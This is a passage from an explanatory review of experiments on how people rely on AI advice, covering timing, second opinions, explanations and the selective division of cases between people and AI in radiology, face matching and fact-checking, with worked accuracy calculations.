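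Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced doctors may also make too little use of accurate advice, as the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did. The mammogram results show no sign of this, since radiologists at all three levels of experience were correct about 80% of the time when the advice was right.

The British readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed far more cancers when the AI missed them too. Their experience may have helped them more with false alarms than with missing marks. Similarly, Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than experienced ones to follow suggestions that made a scan look more suspicious than it was. Like the crews in the flight simulator, radiologists have something to check when the AI raises a false alarm, but not when it misses a tumour.

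## Experiments on when and how the advice appears

An employer usually has to accept the software's error rate, but can choose when staff see its advice and how much information the advice includes. Researchers have tested whether these choices help people reject wrong advice. Many designs do, but they often lead people to reject more correct advice as well, so whether they improve accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong.

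### On request or automatically

People who can choose when to ask for advice might use it only when they need help and otherwise rely on their own judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

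In one experiment, participants could request the model's answer to each question, and in another, the answer appeared automatically. Both experiments also had groups without AI. The participants included in the table gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request experiment: no AI | 41% | 27% | 32% |
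| Request experiment: AI on request | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| Display experiment: no AI | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Display experiment: AI shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 79% |

(The share of wrong answers comes from subtracting the other two.)

By these figures, people who could request advice would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI. Over-reliance rose and accuracy fell by more than a third in one experiment and by about half in the other. Neither experiment could measure under-reliance, because there was hardly any correct advice to reject.

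The results for requested and automatically displayed advice look similar partly because participants who could request advice did so often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions. But researchers tested the two arrangements in separate experiments with different participants. They randomly assigned people within each experiment to have AI or not, but never randomly assigned them to one arrangement or the other. The gaps of one to three percentage points between the two groups with AI therefore can't show which arrangement is safer.

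Putting money at stake made people more careful but did not restore their willingness to answer "I don't know". With nothing at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 32% to 2% when advice was on request and from 35% to 1% when it was automatic. In another experiment, with money at stake, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 38 among participants without AI advice and 74 among those who could request it.

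Replacing "I don't know" with an answer is harmful only if the answer is likely to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these questions correctly, except for the hardest one. With such a model, many participants would have given a correct answer instead of saying they didn't know. The researchers did not test whether people would be equally reluctant to say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right.

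*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic advice with advice on request, using an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Eighty people judged whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and could request it on the other half. They requested it on only 27% of those pairs, perhaps because people feel more able to judge a face than to recall the colour of a turtle.

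Overall accuracy was about the same whether the AI's verdict appeared automatically or people had to ask for it. People did slightly better with automatic verdicts when the AI was right and somewhat better having to ask when it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant. They agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its verdict than when it appeared automatically. On pairs where they didn't ask, they avoided some wrong verdicts but missed a larger number of right ones.

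People who ask for advice also differ from those who don't. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes a study in which people planned events such as a camping trip. Those who requested a plan from ChatGPT had less confidence in themselves and more in AI. The researchers had deleted an important step from each AI plan. People who requested or relied on the AI's plan wrote more detailed plans of their own, but they didn't check its plan thoroughly and missed important information. They made this error of omission even when they had chosen to ask for help.

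In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. If people ask for advice because they doubt themselves, the added confidence may give them less reason to ask next time, even if their skill hasn't changed.

Another weakness of automatic advice is that people may switch it off. Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, tested an assistant that offered advice on every decision, on a random selection, or on a selection chosen to complement the person's abilities. Participants could turn the advice off and on at any time. Advice that seemed irrelevant could prompt them to turn it off, and they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped. People who switch the assistant off avoid its wrong advice but also miss its correct advice. Clinicians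 could similarly miss useful automatic alerts if they learn to dismiss them unread.

A short experiment in which nobody can switch the advice off will therefore overstate how much automatic display helps at work. People may also be more willing to leave advice on when it appears less often, and such an experiment can't measure that benefit.

### Adding a second opinion

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of second opinions on people who judged whether a film review was positive or negative after seeing an AI's verdict. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants always saw another verdict beside the AI's. They followed wrong AI advice less often, but also rejected right AI advice more often. In the first experiment, their accuracy did not change significantly, although they took longer and were more confident when they were right. The second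 experiment found a similar pattern whether the other verdict was labelled as a person's or another AI's.

The reason is that a second opinion often contradicts good advice. Suppose the AI is right on 80 reviews out of 100, and a second reader, whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, is right 70% of the time. The reader will contradict the AI on 14 of the 20 reviews it gets wrong, but also on 24 of the 80 it gets right, so most of the contradictions are mistaken. If the AI were right on 95 reviews, the same reader would, on average, contradict it correctly on 3.5 and incorrectly on 28.5.

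In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let some participants decide when to see a second opinion, while others never saw one. Among all those given the choice, over-reliance again tended to fall and under-reliance to rise, but decisions no longer took more time. People who requested at least one second opinion relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only in the group where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of whole groups, because people who ask may be more careful to begin with. The researchers compared them with similar people who had no such choice, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

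### Answering before seeing the advice

Several designs delay the advice so that people think about the case first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with one that had less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

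Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The three delayed designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. The table combines them and shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice delayed |
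|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The rate at which people followed wrong suggestions fell from 64% to 48%. The paper gives no figure for under-reliance, but the last row, calculated from the two above it, suggests that people also followed correct suggestions less often. The two changes almost cancelled out, because a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions adds about 5 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of 5 points on the rest subtracts about 4.

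This makes it possible to estimate when delaying the advice is worthwhile. If a design raises accuracy by *a* points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *b* points when the advice is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above:

*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The break-even error rate here is 5 ÷ (19 + 5), or about 21%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the delayed designs would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The break-even rate is approximate because it is sensitive to rounding in the 5-point figure, but the same delay can clearly improve accuracy with a poor AI and lower it with a good one.

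People in the delayed designs did no better on a stricter measure, which also required them to choose the best replacement. They got 33% of all questions fully right, compared with 35% for people who saw the advice immediately. They followed 26% of fully wrong suggestions, compared with 30%, but this difference was not significant. The AI alone would have scored 75%.

Participants found the delayed designs more complex, though on average they did not trust them significantly less or feel significantly less willing to use them. Dislike of the delays was concentrated among people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5. They also gained the most, since the rate at which they followed wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. If an employer let staff choose their own design, the people who benefit most from a delay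 might therefore reject it.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues ran a similar test with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight had to record their own findings first. The AI was 94% accurate. Radiologists who answered first ended up with 90% of the findings correct, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI's output immediately. The difference was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

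Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%. The rates for each type of error are more useful, but they were also close. Radiologists who answered first missed 17% of the findings that were present and raised false alarms on 9% of those that were absent. The others missed 16% and raised false alarms on 8%.

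On findings that experts seldom dispute, the radiologists who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66%, compared with 62%) but less often when it was right (94%, compared with 96%), so they over-relied on it less and under-relied on it more. By the formula above, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of these findings. That threshold is a rough guide at best because the groups were so small, but the AI's actual error rate was far below it.

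The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial judgements, and revised about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished judgement takes effort and that people tend to defend what they have already decided. Yet these radiologists took about as long as those who saw the advice immediately. The radiologists who saw it immediately seem to have followed it selectively. They agreed with the AI more than the first group did on findings that needed no urgent treatment, but on critical findings the order made almost no difference.

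Answering first works differently with a chatbot that can discuss a case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of doctors who had its help.

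The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. For doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised their score on these parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The trial did not separate right from wrong advice, so it can't show whether the order affected over-reliance or under-reliance.

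In the same study, doctors who asked the chatbot second pasted their own answers into it along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them even though it had been told to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% when the AI did. A doctor who takes such agreement as independent confirmation is counting the same evidence twice. It might be better for the AI to complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, even if the doctor sees that analysis only after giving an answer.

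*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found no advantage in answering first. The AI's help substantially improved junior specialists' diagnoses in both groups. Those who had it while they reasoned did about as well as those who answered before consulting the AI, and in some cases better. Only five specialists were in the answer-first group.

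### Showing advice only when it disagrees

Answering first worked better when people saw only advice that contradicted them. In another face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge some pairs without AI, some with the AI's verdict shown automatically, and some with the verdict shown only if it differed from their first answer. Out of every 100 pairs in the last arrangement, people's first answers compared with the AI's as follows.

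| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 82.7 | 5.6 |
| First answer wrong | 9.8 | 1.9 |

People's final answers were correct 93.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the AI and 88.3% for their first answers. Even such a small lead over the AI is unusual in these experiments. People switched to the AI's answer in about 59% of the cases where only the AI was right, and in about 16% of the cases where only their first answer was right. With that 16% rate, they had to switch in more than 52% of the cases where only the AI was right to be more accurate than the AI.

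Accuracy with automatic display was 92.3%, not significantly lower than when people saw only the AI's disagreements. When they saw only disagreements, people rejected fewer of the AI's correct verdicts (4.0% of all pairs, compared with 5.6% under automatic display) but agreed with more of its wrong ones (2.8%, compared with 2.1%).

For most of that agreement, the AI's verdict was not shown. On 1.9% of pairs, the person and the AI made the same mistake and no verdict appeared to prompt a second look. When the AI was wrong, people were right about 72% of the time if its verdict appeared automatically and 62% if it appeared only when it disagreed with them. A radiologist who takes the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well faces the same danger.

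Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. They base this partly on the finding that people followed correct verdicts less often when they saw only disagreements than when they saw every verdict. This is to be expected, because a verdict shown only on disagreement always contradicted an answer the person had just given, while many of the automatic verdicts only confirmed what the person would have thought anyway. They find no order that suits every use. Where missed dangers matter most, an employer might accept more needless overrides to avoid silent agreement on an error. Where the AI is very accurate and different errors do about equal harm, rejecting its correct advice is likely to be the bigger problem.

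### How much the advice tells people

An AI can point to a problem without recommending a solution. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, software showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

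Players chose better moves when the software told them what to play, but on the moves that followed they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The "look here" signals improved the immediate move less, but they improved later play. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, the signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, while weaker players gained less from them.

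The software's moves were extremely accurate, so players had little wrong advice to follow. Following its correct advice harmed their play on the moves where it gave none. One player admitted to getting lazy and no longer calculating, which fits the theory of effort crowd-out. Another possible reason is that a computer's best move can lead to a position the player hadn't planned for and doesn't understand. In that case, explaining the idea behind the move might help, but it would do little for a player who had stopped thinking.

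A chess player who gets a "look here" signal also learns that an unusually good or important move is available. The signal is nearly always right, whereas software that marks suspicious regions for a radiologist would give many false alarms.

Adding detail to an AI's verdict doesn't necessarily help people use it. In a further experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 77 people the AI's verdict on every pair of faces, and also showed a percentage for how similar the faces were, either automatically or on request. Overall accuracy did not differ. People requested the percentage on about 13% of pairs, and on those pairs they agreed with the AI less often than usual. They seem to have asked for it when they already doubted the verdict. Agreeing less often lowered their accuracy when the verdict was right and raised it slightly, but not significantly, when the verdict was wrong.

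A system can also show how sure it is, as in experiments that showed fact-checkers an AI's probabilities. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, adding a message about the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no significant difference.

Explaining the AI's advice is the most common way to try to help people tell right advice from wrong. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so accuracy improves only if the AI is right often enough, as it was in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

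Kokje and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations improved performance, others in which they had no effect, and others in which they increased over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

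Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Suppose a wrong answer takes an hour to put right and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. A check that catches every error then saves an average of three minutes per case, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than three minutes. An explanation that cuts the check from five minutes to one makes checking worthwhile. If the explanation takes two minutes to read and the check still takes five, a sensible person will skip both.

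A route drawn through a maze is an explanation that anyone can check by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. A coloured patch on a chest scan shows the radiologist where the software found something, but deciding whether it is a tumour or a scar takes as much skill as before.

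## Experiments on which cases to give to the person and which to the AI

Under selective automation, the AI decides some cases alone and a person decides the rest. This differs from delaying the AI's advice, explaining it or showing it only when it disagrees with the person, all of which leave every decision to the person. An employer using selective automation needs to know which cases the AI would decide better and which the person would. Researchers have measured this with radiologists and with members of the public checking facts.

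### Radiologists with and without AI

To estimate how radiologists weigh AI advice, Agarwal and colleagues used an experiment with 227 professionals, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to clinical histories.

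Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists, who could all be wrong about the same patient.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from those without it. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists also took slightly longer with the AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which reanalyses part of the data, notes that the recorded time includes reading the AI's output and entering answers.

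The average combines large effects in opposite directions. AI advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to correlation neglect, meaning that radiologists treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as separate evidence from their own reading of the same X-ray. They sorted the readings by how this mistake would change the radiologist's estimate.

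| Effect of treating the advice as separate evidence | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their share of the readings, the changes add up to about +0.2 points, which is almost no effect. The radiologists would have done better if they had seen the advice only in the first group. But nobody can sort the cases this way in advance without knowing what the radiologist thinks.

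An alternative explanation is that fear of being sued makes radiologists willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this in which radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. That version fitted the data less well, and radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

### Dividing the X-rays

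An employer knows the AI's probability in advance and can use it to decide who reads each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and, based on the radiologists' own choices, treated a missed condition as twice as bad as a false alarm.

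For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lung that may be pneumonia, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's output. A radiologist with AI is the best choice in few cases. The AI's advice improved radiologists' estimates when its predictions were confident, but the AI alone did better still on those cases, and radiologists did better without the advice when the predictions were uncertain.

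The division that minimises diagnostic errors would also save $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient, compared with having radiologists read everything alone. However, the researchers calculated this from the experiment's data and didn't test the division on new cases. The calculation also treats each condition separately. If a radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway to check the heart, letting the AI settle the question about the lungs may save little time. Breast screening programmes have tried dividing real patients' scans in a similar way.

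Withholding advice when the AI is unsure can also shift the balance between types of error (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, 2025). A hospital that is more concerned about missed tumours than needless biopsies might reject such a design even if it reduced total errors.

An employer could also show the AI's output only to the radiologists it helps. On the main conditions, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits that predict who benefits, using the same 227 radiologists and 15 kinds of finding. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy.

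Both differences were small. Among radiologists with similar calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy), a difference of one standard deviation in accuracy went with a difference of 0.7 percentage points in the benefit from AI, while a one-standard-deviation difference in calibration among similarly accurate radiologists went with 0.5 points. The link with calibration was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of it. These traits are therefore a weak basis for deciding who should see the advice. The results also don't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

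### Finding the best division from one experiment

Testing every possible way to divide cases between the person and the AI would take many experiments. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to predict the results from a single experiment. The method requires an AI whose probabilities are calibrated.

The researchers tell people that the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, let them investigate, and record how often they judge correctly. That share is *V*(*x*). An AI deciding alone would call the statement true if *x* is above 50% and false if it is below, so it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. To get the most right answers, the employer should let the AI decide alone whenever:

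max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

In one fact-checking experiment, people who were told that the AI was 81% confident judged about 79% of statements correctly. The AI alone would be right on 81% of those statements, so it should decide them. People who were told that the AI was 50% confident judged 62% correctly. The AI alone would be right on only 50% of those, so they should go to people.

Selective automation improves accuracy only because people sometimes depart from good advice when they shouldn't. If an employer's staff were ideal decision-makers, the only reason to automate any decision would be to save time.

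The employer must also decide how much to tell people about the cases they do judge. Suppose the AI rates half of them at 24% and half at 81%. The employer could reveal these figures or give people the average, 52.5%, for every case. In the experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when told 24% and 79% when told 81%, an average of 76%. When told something near 52.5%, they were right 62 to 64% of the time, so giving them the average would lower accuracy by at least 12 percentage points.

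Blurring never helps if *V* is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the curve. The average accuracy at two probabilities is then at least as high as the accuracy at their average, so the best policy is to reveal the AI's exact probability on every case that goes to a person.

*V* doesn't have to be convex. If people stopped investigating as soon as the AI seemed fairly sure, their accuracy could fall as *x* moved away from 50%, and a vaguer signal might keep them investigating. Dell'Acqua's argument for a less accurate AI rests on this possibility, which is also the reason to measure *V* before deciding what to reveal.

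The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, not on how the AI words its assessment or whether "65%" describes one kind of statement or an average over easy and hard ones. If that is true, researchers can use *V* to predict the accuracy of untested arrangements.

### The fact-checking test

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, as about 65% were. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which had no access to the web, though participants could search it themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, had a chance of winning $20 that increased with their accuracy, and learned the right answer after each statement.

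People who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. These rates were close because people did better than the AI when its probability was near 50% and worse when it was closer to 0% or 100%. The estimated *V* was approximately convex. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the remaining statements, about 45% of the total, along with the AI's probability.

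In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People shown the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People shown one of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
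| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its advice | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(Human time is an average over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.)

Selective automation with advice was 2.6 points more accurate than showing people the AI's probability on everything, and took less than half as much of their time. It also beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so the people were contributing something. They could contribute nearly as much without advice, since showing them the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its probability gave them little information.

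In the arrangement with three probabilities, participants saw 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on whether the AI rated the statement likely false, uncertain or likely true. They did about as well as people who saw the AI's exact probability, so a simple signal can be enough when a person has to make every decision.

The predictions from the July experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of the September results for all five arrangements. The largest error was for people without AI, who were right on 68.9% of statements, compared with a predicted 67.3%. This is likely because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people, which violates the method's assumption. The violation was small here, but it could be larger in radiology, where the person and the AI examine the same image.

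An employer might also have an algorithm combine people's judgements with the AI's, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes for forecasts. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that the best such combination would be right on 75.3% of the statements. That is barely above the 74.9% from dividing the cases, and it would require a person to judge every case.

These accuracy figures count every error equally, and the AI's decisions were binding. When the AI rates a statement at 70%, it will be wrong three times in ten, and nobody will check. A news organisation that has to answer for its verdicts might not accept that. If it required a human decision every time, its best option among these would be to show people the AI's assessment. Accuracy would then be about 2.6 points lower than with the best division of cases between people and the AI.

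The participants didn't have to defend their verdicts to an editor or a reader. The statements were also politically neutral. On a claim about an election, people might reject AI advice that contradicts their politics, or search only for evidence on one side. *V* would then have a different shape, and the 33% and 69% boundaries would be wrong.

### Overconfidence and neglect of the AI

The fact-checkers gave the AI too little influence mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16% were false. They made these errors even though they saw the right answer after each judgement.

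Under the log-odds rule, each source should have a weight of 1. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of about 1.6 and the AI's about 0.8. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88, which is close to right, and the AI's 0.26, which is far too low.

These opposite mistakes can lead to the same answer. Take the earlier example in which a person's own evidence puts the chance of cancer at 75%, the AI's evidence puts it at 20%, and the right combination is 43%. The radiologists' weights give about 65%. The fact-checkers' weights give:

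1.6 × 1.10 − 0.8 × 1.39 = 0.65, or a probability of about 66%

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that giving the AI's probabilities the right weight would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 0.1 points, while correcting their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points. The fact-checkers' final estimates alone are not enough to work out which of these mistakes was responsible for the lost accuracy.

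The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, since the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the method of estimating the weights. Even so, an employer of professional fact-checkers shouldn't copy a division of cases based on experiments with amateurs.

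Reduced effort was a smaller problem. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. But the researchers estimate that this lowered the quality of people's own evidence only slightly, and mostly on statements the AI rated below 25%.

### The same division with a better AI

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky could also estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, because *V* describes how people respond to a probability, whichever AI gives it. They combined the *V* they had measured in July 2024 with GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements.

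| | GPT-4o without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People shown the AI's probability (projected) | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division (projected) | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having a person make every decision was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but would be 3.4 points worse with Sol. The best division with Sol would still send about one statement in seven to people, but it would improve on full automation by less than half a point. Most of those statements lie near the boundaries, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. Full automation might well be the better choice for this task once an employer counts the cost of people's time.

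The projection assumes that human behaviour stays the same, but it may change. People who notice that Sol is usually right may follow it more often, which would make the projected 83.0% too low. However, the participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't. Sol can search too, so people may find little that it hasn't already found, and may be less accurate on the statements where its confidence is still low. That would make the gain from sending those statements to people even smaller.

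Errors in the official labels make it harder to tell how accurate Sol is. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the label and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. If the same proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol would be clearly wrong on only about 5% of the statements, not 14%. Twenty statements are too few for a precise estimate, but faulty labels may account for many of Sol's apparent errors.

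### Who should assign the cases

The divisions described so far follow a fixed rule based on the AI's probability. An employer could instead let people decide which cases to hand over, since they might know where they need help. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested delegation in both directions on classification tasks where the AI was more accurate than the participants. People and the AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI.

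Participants lacked what Fügener and colleagues call metaknowledge, an accurate sense of what they did and didn't know. Algorithm aversion did not explain the difference. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, participants diligently tried to follow a delegation strategy the researchers had given them. Because people are unaware that they lack metaknowledge, simply encouraging them to use the AI won't fix the problem.

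Suppose, as before, that software reads 85 of 100 scans correctly and a radiologist reads 70 correctly. The software has high confidence in its readings of 80 scans, and 76 of those are right. It has low confidence in the other 20, and nine of those are right. If it passes those 20 to the radiologist, who gets 12 right, the total rises to 88. Even a radiologist who got only ten right would raise it to 86. This is consistent with Fügener and colleagues' finding that the AI benefited even from working with low-performing participants.

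If the radiologist instead chooses which 20 scans to keep, with no idea which ones the software will get wrong, the total falls to 82. On an average set of 20, the radiologist gets 14 right and the software would have got 17. To do better than the software alone, the radiologist would have to recognise scans on which they are more accurate, which requires knowing something about the software's weaknesses as well as their own.

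People's choices also depend on things that should be irrelevant. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two imaginary crops would need. They received a simple rule for one crop and had to work out the other crop's harder rule from experience. They could hand any prediction to an AI.

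When the AI made the best possible predictions for the easy crop but systematic errors on the hard one, people delegated fewer of the easy predictions to it. When the errors were on the easy crop, people could become more willing to delegate predictions for the hard one. In both cases, the AI's errors on one crop gave no information about its accuracy on the other. A radiologist who sees software fail on rare diseases might likewise stop using it for common ones, where it works well. A fixed rule set separately for each task avoids this mistake.

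More elaborate rules come from a field of computer science called learning to defer. An algorithm is trained on past cases with known answers, along with the AI's and people's judgements of them, and learns to send each new case to the AI or a person, whichever is likely to do better. Such a rule can use more than the AI's confidence. If radiologists are unusually good at spotting fractures, it can send them suspected fractures even when the AI's confidence is fairly high.

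Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky object that these methods usually assume people will perform the same way regardless of which cases they receive and what they learn about them. In the fact-checking test, the accuracy of people without AI would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of people who saw one of the three probabilities. For the statements that the AI rated as likely false, people who saw a probability were right 73% of the time. *V* predicted this figure, whereas the accuracy of people without AI implied 61%.

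*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) treats a radiologist who sees the AI's output and one who doesn't as two different experts, and uses an algorithm to choose between them and the AI. The paper reanalyses data from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the AI outperformed the radiologists on some cases but not others, and its guidance only sometimes helped them.

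Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, present an algorithm that decides whether to consult a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It can adjust to changes in the cost of a person's time without retraining, so a hospital could send fewer scans to its radiologists on a busy night. On three tasks, including one with data from radiologists working with AI, its rules did about as well as the alternatives or better.

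The main obstacle to such methods is a shortage of data. To learn when a radiologist needs the AI's advice, an algorithm needs records of radiologists working both with and without it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* describes the dataset from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues as the only suitable public one. To test the method on two larger collections of X-rays, the researchers had to simulate both the AI's answers and the answers radiologists would give after seeing them. These tests can show that the algorithm works, but not that real radiologists would respond as the simulation assumes.

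A hospital that adopts selective automation stops collecting radiologists' readings of the scans that the software decides alone. Without those readings, it can't tell whether the division of cases is still right after the software, the scanners or the patients change. It could find out by continuing to send a small random sample of those scans to radiologists who don't know what the software decided.

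## Workplace field experiments on optional and compulsory use

Dividing cases between a person and an AI by formula requires good data on both. Many employers have the simpler problem of a tool that staff barely use. They must decide whether to require staff to use it and whether to let them overrule it. Some companies have tested these choices on their own staff and measured the effect on sales or profits.

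### Three weeks of compulsory use

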